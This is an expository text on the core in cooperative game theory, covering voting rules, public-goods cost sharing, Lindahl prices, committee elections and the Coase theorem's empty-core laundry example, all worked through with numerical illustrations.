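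The reform without payments is therefore the only possible core outcome. It is in the core exactly when the reform's total value is non-negative for every coalition large enough to defeat it. In the three-member committee, this condition would hold if member 1's loss were 2 or less, but it is 3.

Majority rule can thus have a core here without a veto player, because a majority voting on a reform cannot take away what the reform is worth to someone else, as it could take the minority's whole share when dividing a pot. Unanimity allows many more core outcomes because supporters can no longer pass the reform without compensating its opponents. All of this assumes that a blocking coalition is not bound by earlier payment agreements. Lazrak and Zhang drop this assumption when they study binding promises.

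### When larger coalitions gain more

A game is *convex* if a member who joins a larger coalition adds at least as much as he or she would add to a smaller coalition within it. For coalitions S ⊆ T and a member i outside both,

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Every convex game has an unblocked outcome, and the proof constructs one. The members line up in any order, and each is paid what he or she adds to the value of the group ahead. These payments add up to v(N). If the members of any coalition C lined up in the same order without the others, each would have no one new ahead, so by convexity each would add no more than before. These contributions sum to v(C), so the original payments give C at least v(C), and C cannot block.

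Under unanimity the committee's game is convex. When members join one at a time, the first two add nothing and the last adds 1, so the different orders give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These are the corners of the core, and their average is one third each. Shapley showed that in every convex game the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders, is the centre of gravity of the core's corners, so a division that is fair by that standard is also stable. Under majority rule the game is not convex, because member 1 adds 0 to member 2 alone but −3 to members 2 and 3 together.

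Convexity is sufficient for a non-empty core but not necessary. In two examples from Endriss, single players earn nothing and the three pairs earn 7, 6 and 5. Weighting each pair's earnings by 1/2 gives a total of 9. If all three players together earn 10, the core is non-empty, although the game is not convex because player 3 adds 6 to player 1 alone but only 3 to players 1 and 2 together. If all three earn 8, the core is empty, even though any two disjoint coalitions would earn at least as much by merging as they do separately.

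### Voting without money

If members cannot pay one another, a winning coalition blocks an alternative only when all its members prefer the same other alternative. Majority rule over two alternatives then always has a core, because at most one of the two can beat the other. With three alternatives, majority preferences can cycle. If three members rank them a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b, two prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

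In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved that a voting rule with a finite list of alternatives has a nonempty core for all individual preferences without cycles if and only if the list is shorter than the rule's Nakamura number. This number is the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. In a three-member committee with majority rule, any two winning coalitions overlap, but the three two-member coalitions have no common member, so the number is 3.

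If the core is empty, then for each alternative there is another that some winning coalition prefers. Because there are finitely many alternatives, following these preferences from one to the next eventually leads back to an earlier one. The resulting cycle involves no more coalitions than there are alternatives. If there are fewer alternatives than Nakamura's number, these coalitions have a member in common, and that person's own preferences would have to be cyclic.

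Raising the quota increases the number of alternatives for which an unblocked outcome is guaranteed. If q of n members must agree, each winning coalition can leave out at most n − q people, so it takes n/(n − q) coalitions, rounded up, to leave out everyone at least once. An unblocked outcome is guaranteed if there are fewer alternatives than this. In a committee of 100, the limit is two alternatives under simple majority and nine under a quota of 90. If one member has a veto, every winning coalition includes that member, and there is no limit.

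Money increases the number of outcomes because members choose payments as well as an alternative. The reform with a payment of 1 is a different outcome from the reform with a payment of 1.1, so even two alternatives produce infinitely many outcomes. Without a veto player, Nakamura's number is at most n, since each member is left out of some winning coalition. The core is therefore empty for some values, but not all, as the five-member committee shows.

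In the three-member committee, a cycle needs only three outcomes:

| Current outcome | Utilities | Pair that prefers the next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reform, no payments | (−3, 2, 2) | Members 1 and 2 |
| Status quo, member 1 pays 2.5 to member 2 | (−2.5, 2.5, 0) | Members 1 and 3 |
| Status quo, member 1 pays 1.5 to member 3 | (−1.5, 0, 1.5) | Members 2 and 3, who return to the first |

### Policies with more than one dimension

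Political scientists found similar instability without side payments when they modeled policies as points in a space. A decision about one budget has one dimension, and a decision about both school and road spending has two. In the simplest model, each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it.

In one dimension, majority rule has a core. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal point beats any other policy, because the median voter and everyone on the side away from that policy form a majority that prefers the median voter's ideal point. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that in two or more dimensions a core usually requires a special symmetry. For example, one voter's ideal point can be at the centre, with the other voters' ideal points paired on opposite sides of it.

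Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, emphasises that this arrangement is fragile. With five voters in two dimensions, suppose one of the outer voters shifts slightly, so that the line between that voter and the opposite one misses the centre. These two voters, and the voter on the far side of the line from the centre, would then prefer to move the policy from the centre towards the line, and the three form a majority. McKelvey and Schofield (1987), in *Generalized symmetry conditions at a core point*, derived similar symmetry conditions for any voting rule.

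McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when the core is empty, a chain of majority votes can generally connect almost any two policies. Someone who controls the order of votes could therefore reach a policy that is worse for everyone than some available alternative. In the three-outcome cycle above, for example, majority votes lead from the efficient reform to a status quo that all three members would agree to leave.

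Real votes might not move policy that far. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that plausible sequences of votes tend to end near the centre. They measure this with the *yolk*, which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is for someone who controls the agenda to move policy away from the centre.

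A higher quota also makes it easier for a core to exist. Suppose q of n voters must agree to replace a policy. Saari found that a core containing some voter's ideal point can survive small changes in preferences exactly when the policy space has at most 2q − n dimensions. A committee of nine that needs five votes can have such a core in only one dimension, but with seven votes the limit is five. Within these limits, some preferences produce a core that survives small changes, but others may leave the core empty. Saari's work corrected earlier limits by Norman Schofield and Richard McKelvey, after Jeffrey Banks found an error in their proofs.

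Saari illustrates the effect with papal elections. When a simple majority of cardinals was enough, disputes sometimes produced a pope and a rival antipope. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council introduced a two-thirds rule. A rival could then replace a pope who had just enough support to be elected only by persuading half of that pope's supporters to switch.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, reached a similar conclusion by restricting how preferences are distributed. Under their conditions, no alternative can beat the average voter's ideal policy if change requires a 64% majority, however many dimensions the policy has.

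Saari's limit on dimensions is roughly the number of voters who must change sides to overturn a decision. He suggests that winning over each of these voters may take a separate issue, and notes that people sometimes call such new issues "bribes". Side payments easily provide such issues. In a committee of n, payments that sum to zero add n − 1 dimensions, whereas the limit under majority rule is one or two. Saari's theorem does not apply directly, because everyone prefers more money, so nobody has an ideal payment. The fixed pot is the clearest case of the same problem, because all its dimensions are money and no division is stable without a veto player.

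## What changes when the project has a cost to be shared?

The committee's reform cost nothing to carry out, so members used money only to compensate or win over one another. But someone has to pay for a streetlight, a flood barrier or a park, so the group must decide who pays as well as whether to go ahead. Economists call such projects *public goods* because everyone can use them without leaving less for others.

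### Coalitions that pay their own way

Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, studied a core in which a coalition that rejects a proposal must pay for the public good without expecting any contribution from outsiders.

Suppose that a single project costs c and is worth bᵢ to member i, with no bᵢ below zero. Let b(S) be the sum of these benefits over coalition S. The coalition can build the project and gain b(S) − c, or do nothing and gain 0, so

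v(S) = max(0, b(S) − c).

Any coalition that can afford the project may build it, so this setting has no voting rule. Outsiders cannot push a coalition S below v(S), since the worst they can do is contribute nothing. This assumes that nobody dislikes the project, unlike the committee's reform, which member 1 disliked.

When benefits are non-negative, the game is convex, so its core is non-empty. A new member adds nothing if the coalition still cannot afford the project, part of his or her benefit if joining makes the project affordable, and the whole benefit if the coalition could already pay. Since larger coalitions have larger total benefits, a newcomer never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, point out that the game is also convex for any service where adding a user to a larger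 group costs no more than adding that user to a smaller group inside it.

Take three members with benefits of 6, 5 and 4, and a project that costs 9.

| Coalition | Total benefit | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Any single member | 6, 5 or 4 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 11 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 10 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 9 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 15 | 6 |

If the members split the cost equally, each pays 3 and their utilities are (3, 2, 1). Members 1 and 2 get 5 together but could secure only 2 on their own. Members 1 and 3 get 4 and could secure 1, while members 2 and 3 get 3 and could secure nothing. Equal shares are therefore in the core.

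Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, show that when a single project is worth more than it costs, the core consists of all the ways of paying for it in which each member pays at least zero and at most his or her own benefit. A member who paid more than that benefit would do better by refusing to take part. If a member received money instead of paying, the others could build the project without that member and keep the money. When every payment is within these limits, no coalition can gain by leaving, because it would have to cover the whole cost itself, and it was paying no more than that before.

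Equal shares of 3 pass in the example because every member's benefit is more than 3. With benefits of 8, 5 and 2 they would fail, since member 3 would pay 3 for something worth 2.

The core can be very large, and adding people doesn't necessarily shrink it. If a town's 1,000 residents each value a project at 1 and it costs 500, one core outcome charges everybody 0.50, and another charges half the residents 1 and the rest nothing. The half who pay gain nothing overall, but they can't do better by leaving, because they would still have to raise the full 500 among themselves. Edgeworth's traders, by contrast, could escape a bad bargain by finding another partner.

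### Lindahl prices

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed a way to choose both the size of a public good and each person's payment. Because everyone receives the same amount of a public good, he let the price per unit differ from person to person. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, everyone wants the same amount at their personal prices, and those prices add up to the cost of a unit.

Suppose the three members are planning a park on land that costs 9 per hectare. When the park covers g hectares, a little more land is worth 6 − g per hectare to member 1, 5 − g to member 2 and 4 − g to member 3. At an equal price of 3 per hectare, they would want parks of 3, 2 and 1 hectares. At personal prices of 4, 3 and 2, each wants exactly 2 hectares, and the prices add up to 9. Two hectares is also the efficient size, because the last bit of land is worth as much to the three together as it costs.

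Foley proved that Lindahl equilibria are in the core. Suppose a coalition wanted to leave and build a park of another size g′, with payments that made all its members better off. Each member could have had g′ at their personal price and chose not to, so each must now pay less than that price times g′. The coalition therefore raises less than the sum of its members' prices times g′. But even the prices of everyone, inside and outside the coalition, would together raise only the cost of g′, so the coalition cannot pay for its park.

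When a group either builds a single project or doesn't, a Lindahl price is a payment no larger than the member's benefit. The Lindahl outcomes are then exactly the core outcomes, including the lopsided one in the town of 1,000. When the size of the good can vary, the core usually contains other outcomes too, and Thomas Muench showed in 1972 that these can remain even when the number of people becomes very large.

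Lindahl prices give members a reason to understate how much they value the project. If member 1 claims to value extra land at only 5 − g, the calculation gives a park of 5/3 hectares and a price of 10/3 for member 1. The park is smaller, but member 1's gain rises from 2 to about 3.06. The other two members' gains fall from 2 to about 1.39 each.

### Enjoying the project without paying

A more basic problem with assuming that a coalition expects nothing from outsiders is that the outsiders may build the project anyway. Suppose member 3 refuses to contribute to the 9-unit project. It is still worth 11 to members 1 and 2, so they gain by building it, and if it is a streetlight, they cannot stop member 3 from using it. Member 3 then gets 4 without paying, compared with a net gain of 1 under equal shares.

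Member 2 could reason in the same way, because the project is worth 10 to members 1 and 3. To give members 2 and 3 what they each hoped to get by staying out, an agreement would have to give them a total of 9, but the whole group gains only 6. So if people who leave can count on the others to act in their own interest, no agreement is stable. The core exists in this example because, under Foley's definition, people who leave get nothing from a project that others pay for.

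One can defend the definition as a description of bargaining before construction begins. Members 1 and 2 might refuse to build anything unless member 3 signs. But once member 3 had left, they would lose 2 by carrying out this threat, so member 3 might not believe it. The threat is more credible when every contribution is necessary. If each member's benefit were 4, no two members' benefits would cover the cost, and anyone who left would expect to get nothing.

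Another reply is to change the rules under which people contribute. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard designed a procedure that chooses the level of a public good from members' reported demands. Its Nash equilibria, in which each member's report is a best response to the others' reports, are efficient. Ledyard and Groves (1980) then proved that such equilibria exist in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, since a member's best report depends on the others' reports.

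### A collection with refunds

Bagnoli and Lipman found that a much simpler procedure can work. Each member gives a collector any amount from zero upwards. If the total covers the cost, the collector builds the project. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

In the example with benefits of 6, 5 and 4, contributions of 3 each are a Nash equilibrium, because a member who gave less would lose the project and one who gave more would gain nothing. The same is true of any contributions that add up to 9 without exceeding anyone's benefit, so every core outcome is an equilibrium. These are also strong Nash equilibria, meaning that no coalition can profit by changing its contributions together.

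There are also bad equilibria, such as the one where nobody contributes, which persists because no single member values the project at its full cost of 9. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out such equilibria by asking how members should behave if others occasionally make mistakes. In their example, two people each value a streetlight at 0.6, and it costs 1. The equilibrium where both give nothing can still survive small mistakes if the most likely mistake is to give the full 1, because the light then gets built without the other person's help.

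But giving 1 for something worth 0.6 is a strange mistake, since a smaller contribution is never worse and is sometimes better. If neither person ever gives as much as 0.6, a contribution of 0.4 or less is never enough to cover the cost, while a larger one sometimes is. That leaves only contributions between 0.4 and 0.6. Each person then gives more than 0.4, so either would gain by making up any shortfall, and the streetlight gets built.

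The general theorem applies the same two steps to any number of people. First, members discard any contribution that is never better and sometimes worse than another. Second, their choices among the remaining contributions must be sensible even if others make small mistakes among those contributions. The resulting outcomes are exactly the core. The collector may return any excess, as long as giving one more unit never increases a member's refund by more than one unit.

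The result can fail with a single collection when the group can buy several units. Bagnoli and Lipman give an example in which two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so buying both is efficient. One person must then contribute at least 1.15. By giving 1 less, that person would lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them, so no equilibrium of a single collection is efficient. Bagnoli and Lipman restore the result by holding a separate collection for each additional light and applying a stricter test of which equilibria are plausible.

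All of this assumes members know one another's benefits. A member unsure what the others will give may gamble on a smaller contribution, and the project may then fail even though it is worth building. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that a small amount of uncertainty changes little with one project, because when information is slightly incomplete there is still an equilibrium close to each core equilibrium. Even with full information, though, members have to coordinate. Contributions of (3, 3, 3) and (0, 5, 4) are both equilibria, and member 1 much prefers the second, but if member 1 gives nothing while the others give 3 each, the collection fails.

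### Charging for access

A group can deal with free riders directly if it can keep people out, as with a private road or a subscription service. Moulin and Shenker analyse procedures in which each person reports the most he or she would pay, and the reports determine who gets access and how those people split the cost. They require that nobody receives a subsidy, that honest participants never end up worse off, and that anyone who offers enough gets in.

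For a project with a fixed cost, their best-known procedure first offers everyone an equal share of the cost. It drops anyone whose reported benefit is less than that share, divides the cost equally among those who remain, and repeats until everyone left accepts. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 report benefits of 6, 5 and 2, and the cost is 9. The first offer is 3 each, and member 3 drops out. The second is 4.5 each, which members 1 and 2 accept. Member 3 is excluded from the project, although including them would add nothing to its cost.

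If member 2's benefit were 4 instead of 5, member 2 would refuse the second offer. Member 1 would then be asked to pay the full cost of 9 and would also refuse. The group would not build the project, although it is worth 12 to the three members combined.

The procedure also works with unequal shares and with costs that depend on who has access, provided nobody's share rises when more people join. Moulin and Shenker call this condition *cross-monotonicity*, and it makes the procedure coalition-proof when members cannot pay one another.

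To see why, suppose that a group misreports so that some of its members gain and none loses. Let A be the set of people who get access when everyone is honest, and let B be the set who get access after the misreporting. Everyone in A is willing to pay the share charged in A. Everyone in B is truly willing to pay the share charged in B, since the outsiders reported honestly and no member of the group ended up worse off. By cross-monotonicity, nobody's share is higher when the two sets are combined, so everyone in the combined set would accept. When everyone is honest, the procedure starts with everyone and offers the people in the combined set shares no higher than these, so it never drops any of them. A therefore contains all of B, which means that shares in B are no lower than in A and nobody can have gained.

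Conversely, Moulin and Shenker report that if a procedure covers the cost exactly, meets their three requirements and resists manipulation by groups in this way, it gives people the same welfare as some procedure with cross-monotonic shares.

This protection holds only if members cannot make side payments. With benefits of 6, 4 and 2, member 1 could pay 1.5 to member 3 to claim a benefit of 3. All three would then accept the first offer, which makes the outcome efficient in this case, and their utilities would be (1.5, 1, 0.5) instead of zero.

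Without such deals, the procedure can waste only a limited amount of value. Someone who refuses when k people remain must value the project at less than c/k, so if everyone eventually drops out, their benefits total less than c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The sum in brackets is Hₙ, the nth harmonic number. Building the project would have cost c, so the loss is less than c(Hₙ − 1), though it can come as close to this as one likes. With three people and a cost of 9, the limit is 7.5, which the loss approaches when the benefits are just below 9, 4.5 and 3. With 100 people, the limit is about 4.2 times the cost.

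Moulin and Shenker proved that, for general costs, no cross-monotonic way of sharing the cost has a smaller worst loss than charging each person the Shapley value of the cost. For a project of fixed cost, this means equal shares. They prefer this approach to efficient strategy-proof rules, which use Groves payments and need not cover the cost. With benefits of 6, 5 and 4 and a cost of 9, the only such rule that meets their requirements would give all three people access and charge them nothing, leaving the whole cost unpaid.

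Whenever the procedure wastes value, its outcome is inefficient and therefore outside the core. The loss also limits how much smaller coalitions can gain by objecting. The benefits of everyone who is left out, plus all the payments, never exceed cHₙ, so the part that falls on coalition S cannot exceed cHₙ either. If S left and built the project for all its members, it would recover that part but have to pay c, so its total gain would be at most c(Hₙ − 1).

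### Credits instead of money

*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to obtain a result about groups that cannot use money. The paper considers a resource such as a telescope, whose data many research teams can share. The operator can provide it in only a limited fraction of many rounds and may exclude some teams in any round. Each team has a fixed share of influence, and the value it places on access varies randomly from round to round.

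A coalition blocks if it could use its share of the available rounds to make every member better off. In the approximate version, it blocks only if every member's utility would rise by more than a factor of 1 + γ, plus a small allowance for chance that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one does not add up different people's utilities.

Each team starts with artificial credits in proportion to its share. In every round, the operator runs a cost-sharing procedure as if access cost one credit. Credits are worthless once the rounds are over, so instead of reporting its true values, each team multiplies them by a constant chosen so that its credits last almost exactly to the end.

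Onyeze and colleagues prove that with Moulin and Shenker's equal-share procedure, this behaviour can form an approximate Nash equilibrium. No team can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to another strategy, even one that reacts to past reports. With high probability, the resulting allocation is in the approximate core with γ = Hₙ − 1, so a coalition can block only if every member would get more than Hₙ times what it has, apart from the small allowance. This factor is 11/6 for three teams and about 5.2 for 100.

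The loss in money becomes a factor because teams spend all their credits. Measure each team's value in credits, using its own constant. In any round, the coalition's total value from access is at most its net gain under the procedure plus Hₙ. Suppose that the coalition's share of the rounds is s, so that it spends s credits per round on average. If it controlled that share itself, the total value it could get per round would be at most

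(U − s) + sHₙ = U + s(Hₙ − 1),

where U is the value it already gets. Teams never pay more than their reported value, so s is at most U. The alternative is therefore worth at most HₙU, and it cannot give every member more than Hₙ times as much as before.

An example with three teams shows why this factor cannot be smaller. In some rounds, one team has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. In the other, shared rounds, the three teams have values just below 1, 1/2 and 1/3, in random order. The equal-share procedure never provides access in the shared rounds, because the team with the lowest value refuses first and the others then refuse too. If the operator provided access in the shared rounds instead of the single-team rounds, every team would get almost 11/6 times as much.

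If teams can adjust their reports only by choosing a multiplier, a simpler rule removes the factor. It gives everyone access when the reports total at least one credit and charges each team in proportion to its report. The outcome is then in the core, apart from the small allowance. If teams could report any values, however, they could understate their own and let others pay.

The guarantee applies only to equilibria in which nobody runs out of credits early. Onyeze and colleagues acknowledge that other equilibria may exist. If the other teams spend too fast, a team's best response may be to do the same, since nobody will be left to share the cost later.

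### Shares of a common budget

A coalition can also have a claim on public money rather than its members' own money. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how a city should spend a fixed sum. If everyone has an equal claim, a tenth of the voters should be able to decide how to spend a tenth of the budget. Voters cannot pay one another, so a coalition blocks only if its share can fund an alternative that makes every member better off.

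Electing a committee of k members is a special case in which each seat costs the same. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) gives each of the n voters one dollar and prices each seat at n/k dollars. Voters approve as many candidates as they like and want as many of these as possible to win. Suppose six voters fill three seats, so each seat costs 2 dollars. Four voters approve a, b and c, and the other two approve only d. The committee {a, b, c} is not in the core, because the last two voters can afford to elect d. {a, b, d} is in the core, because the four voters already have two winners, which is all their 4 dollars can buy.

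If the committee could include fractions of candidates, Lindahl's approach would always give a core outcome. For whole candidates, whether a core committee always exists had been an open question since Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced this version of the core in 2017. Goel and colleagues proved that one exists for up to eight voters. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves it for any number of voters, candidates and seats. It also gives an algorithm that finds such a committee in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the election. The existence theorem has a computer-checked proof in Lean.

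Their proof uses imaginary payments, much as Foley's uses prices. Each voter has one dollar, pays some of it to winning candidates whom he or she approves, and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must satisfy three conditions:

- A voter's reserve is at least as large as any payment that the voter makes.
- No winner receives more than n/k, the price of a seat.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.

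If such payments exist, no coalition can block. Suppose that a coalition proposes a different set of candidates and that all its members prefer it. Each member must then approve more of the new candidates than of the winners the proposal drops. Let each member keep paying the winners who remain, and pay the full reserve to each new candidate whom the member approves. By the first condition, each member's hypothetical payments total at least a dollar. By the other two conditions, no candidate in the proposal can collect more than the price of a seat, and the new ones collect less. The coalition therefore has fewer dollars than the proposal costs.

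In the example, the four voters can each pay 1/3 to a and 1/3 to b and keep 1/3. The other two can each pay 1/2 to d and keep 1/2. Candidate c's supporters then have 4/3 left, which is less than 2. No payments work for {a, b, c}, because d's two supporters approve none of the winners and must keep their full 2 dollars.

To show that suitable payments always exist, Becker and colleagues choose the committee and payments together. They maximise a quantity that is larger when voters spread their dollars more evenly, subject to the first two conditions. If a losing candidate's supporters still had enough in reserve to buy a seat, replacing some winner with that candidate would increase the quantity. This cannot happen at the maximum, so the third condition also holds. The payments also rule out deviations in which voters and candidates take part fractionally, a stronger property that Becker and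 colleagues call *core+*. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends the definition of core+ to projects of unequal cost and voters who give each project a numerical value.

The existence theorem depends on approval voting. The core can be empty if voters instead rank the candidates and care only about their highest-ranked winner. For example, suppose nine voters with one dollar each fill five seats, so a seat costs 1.8 dollars. The voters form three groups of three, and each group has its own three candidates, whom its members rank a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b ahead of everyone else. With five seats, some group elects at most one of its own candidates. If that candidate is a, two of the group's voters prefer c, and their 2 dollars can buy a seat. The same happens with b or c, and a group with no winner of its own can also block, so no committee is in the core.

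Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, ask how close one can get to the core when voters only rank the outcomes. They assume that any two outcomes can be combined into a third, which costs no more than the two together and which every voter likes at least as much as either. Sets of projects satisfy this assumption if nobody dislikes an extra project.

In Song and Nguyen's version of Lindahl equilibrium, each voter has a random income in tokens and buys the best outcome this income can cover at personal prices. A producer chooses the mix of outcomes that earns the most for the available budget. The random incomes make demand change smoothly with prices, and they prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the income distribution has no jumps. The mix may contain fractions of outcomes, so they use a lottery to turn it into something the group can carry out.

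For any α ≥ 0, there is a lottery in which each result represents only some of the voters, but each voter has at least a 1 − e^(−α) chance of being represented. Among the represented voters, the number who prefer any alternative is at most α + 1 times that alternative's fair share. If an alternative costs a given fraction of the budget, its fair share is that fraction of all voters. With α = 1, each voter has at least a 63% chance of representation and the factor is 2. With α = 3, the chance is at least 95% and the factor is 4.

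Song and Nguyen also construct a single outcome that covers everyone. They serve most voters with part of the budget, then repeat the process for those left out with smaller and smaller sums. This gives a factor of 6.24, compared with 32 in the best earlier result for general preferences. No factor below 2 can be guaranteed in every case. When the number of alternatives to check is manageable, they can compute an outcome with a factor of 11.6 in polynomial time.

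With a factor of 6.24, as many as 62% of the voters might still prefer an alternative that costs only a tenth of the budget. If an alternative costs more than about 16% of the budget, the guarantee offers no protection, because it allows all the voters to prefer it.

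## Does bargaining fail when the core is empty?

If the core is empty, then whatever the group decides, some coalition can object. This seems to conflict with the *Coase theorem*. In the version used here, if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient decision whoever holds the rights.

The economist Ronald Coase argued for this in 1960 with examples such as a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the damage is greater than the cattle are worth, a rancher who is liable for it will keep fewer cattle. If he is not liable, the neighbour will pay him to keep fewer. The herd is the same size in both cases, and the law only determines who pays.

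Economists have stated the Coase theorem in many ways. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a version he considers valid, which assumes that the parties are rational and transacting is free. Free transacting here includes transferable utility and costless information, so everyone knows everything about everyone else. For the decision also to be the same whoever holds the rights, he adds that wealth must not affect what people want or limit what they can offer. Quasi-linear utility meets the first of these extra conditions.

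With two parties, the theorem and the core agree. The only coalitions are each party alone and both together, so the core is non-empty whenever they can do at least as well together as apart. With three parties, two can form a coalition that excludes the third.

### Two polluters and a laundry

In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C. The three firms' combined profit is highest, at $40,000, if both factories close and only the laundry operates. The table gives each coalition's profits in thousands of dollars, using figures from Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, and from Robson's later work on the same example.

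| Coalition | Factories not liable | Factories liable |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 3 | 0 |
| {B} | 8 | 0 |
| {C} | 24 | 40 |
| {A,B} | 15 | 0 |
| {A,C} | 31 | 40 |
| {B,C} | 36 | 40 |
| {A,B,C} | 40 | 40 |

If the factories are not liable, they may pollute freely. A earns 3 and B earns 8 separately, or 15 together if they merge. If the laundry, C, pays A to close, B still operates, and A and C have 31 between them. If the laundry pays B instead, B and C have 36. These figures imply that the smoke costs the laundry 4 if only A operates, 9 if only B does and 16 if both do.

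If the factories are liable, they need the laundry's permission to operate. The laundry can refuse and earn 40. Together the factories could offer at most 15 for permission, which would not cover the damage of 16.

By the balancedness test from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is empty when the factories are not liable. Giving each pair a weight of 1/2 yields (15 + 31 + 36)/2 = 41, but the three firms have only 40 to divide. When the factories are liable, the same weights yield (0 + 40 + 40)/2 = 40, and the division (0, 0, 40) satisfies every coalition. It is the only core outcome because the laundry can secure all 40 by itself. Liability thus determines whether the core is empty, as the voting rule does in the committee, where the core is empty under majority rule but not under unanimity.

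The smoke empties the core only if the factories also gain enough by merging. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, lowers their merged profit from 15 to 12, which reduces the weighted total to 39.5 and puts divisions such as (4, 8, 28) in the core. The core is nonempty for any merged profit up to 13. Gonzalez and Marciano (2017), in *De nouveaux éclairages sur le théorème de Coase et la vacuité*, report a related objection by Jean Magnan de Bornier, who showed that the core is never empty in this setting if the polluters cannot merge.

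### Coase's reply

Aivazian and Callen supposed that the laundry pays the factories to close and that firms A, B and C end up with 4.75, 9.75 and 25.5. B and C together have 35.25, but they could get 36 by making their own agreement. That would leave A with only 3, and A could then offer B a better deal, after which C could make an offer to A. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would recontract endlessly.

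In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He followed the cycle for six rounds, assuming that each new pair split its gain equally. The agreements kept changing, but each firm's average profit soon settled.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm operates independently | 3 | 8 | 24 | 35 |
| Pairs keep replacing one another (average) | 4.33 | 9.33 | 25.33 | 39 |
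| The laundry pays both factories to close | 4.75 | 9.75 | 25.5 | 40 |

Every pair earns 4 more together than its members earn separately, so in the long run each firm gains 4/3. All three would do better under the original agreement. Firms that foresaw the cycle might therefore decide not to start it, much as a prudent firm might stay in a cartel despite the short-term profit from leaving. But if B and C expected their own agreement to last, they would still leave the original one. Coase did not insist on this argument.

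He put more weight on contracts. In the cycle, firms break agreements whenever they like, whereas real contracts usually run for a fixed time and penalise anyone who breaks them. He suggested that each factory should pay the laundry 10 if it reopened, and that the laundry should pay 20 to the excluded factory if it made a separate deal with the other. No pair would then gain by leaving. B and C would have 36 − 20 = 16 instead of 35.25, and A and B, if they reopened together, would have 15 − 20 = −5 instead of 14.5.

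This makes the efficient agreement stable once the firms have signed it, but B and C might sign a binding contract with each other first. Then A would operate and earn 3, and the three firms would earn 39 in total. They could still gain 1 by closing A, and since A could no longer draw B or C into a separate deal, the bargain would effectively have only two sides. The firms could reach the efficient decision, but A would get at most 4 instead of 4.75. Binding contracts can therefore end the cycle, as Peter Bernholz argued in 1997, but the division of the money may depend on who signs first.

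### How special is the example?

Robson shows that any three-party bargain in which full cooperation is efficient can be reduced to a simple form. The reduction subtracts from each coalition's worth what its members could earn separately, then divides by the gain from full cooperation. Single players are then worth 0, the whole group is worth 1, and each pair is worth between 0 and 1. Robson calls this an asymmetric majority game, because any two players can win something without the third, but some pairs may win more than others.

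The core of this game is non-empty exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to at most 2. In the laundry example, full cooperation adds 5 to the firms' separate profits and each pair adds 4, so each pair is worth 0.8 and the total is 2.4. In the three-member committee under majority rule, full cooperation adds 4 to what the members can secure separately. The pairs are worth 0.75, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 2.5.

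If each pair's worth is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the core is nonempty with probability 5/6. A pair's shortfall is 1 minus its worth. The core is empty when the three shortfalls add up to less than 1, and the shortfalls that meet this condition fill one sixth of the unit cube.

Robson concludes that an empty core is the exception in three-party bargaining. But the calculation counts possible games, and the games people actually play may be distributed very differently. For example, if three people divide a fixed pot by majority vote, any two of them can take the whole pot, so the core is always empty.

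### Costs of making and breaking agreements

Coase also objected to giving so much attention to a world without transaction costs, which he thought useful only as a step towards studying the real one. In 2003 Aivazian and Callen replied that transaction costs could make the problem worse. They assumed that an agreement among x parties costs xᵏ, with k greater than 1, so the cost rises more than proportionally with the number of parties.

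An agreement among all three costs 3ᵏ, while the three pairs, each with a balancing weight of 1/2, cost a total of 3 × 2ᵏ/2. With k = 2, these costs are 9 and 6. They reduce what the whole group has by 3 more than they reduce what it needs to satisfy the pairs, so an empty core stays empty.

Guzzini and Palestrini point out that other costs have different effects. If each agreement costs 1 regardless of how many people sign it, the whole group pays 1 and the weighted pairs pay 1.5, so a core becomes more likely. If the cost is 1 per person, both pay 3 and the likelihood of a core doesn't change.

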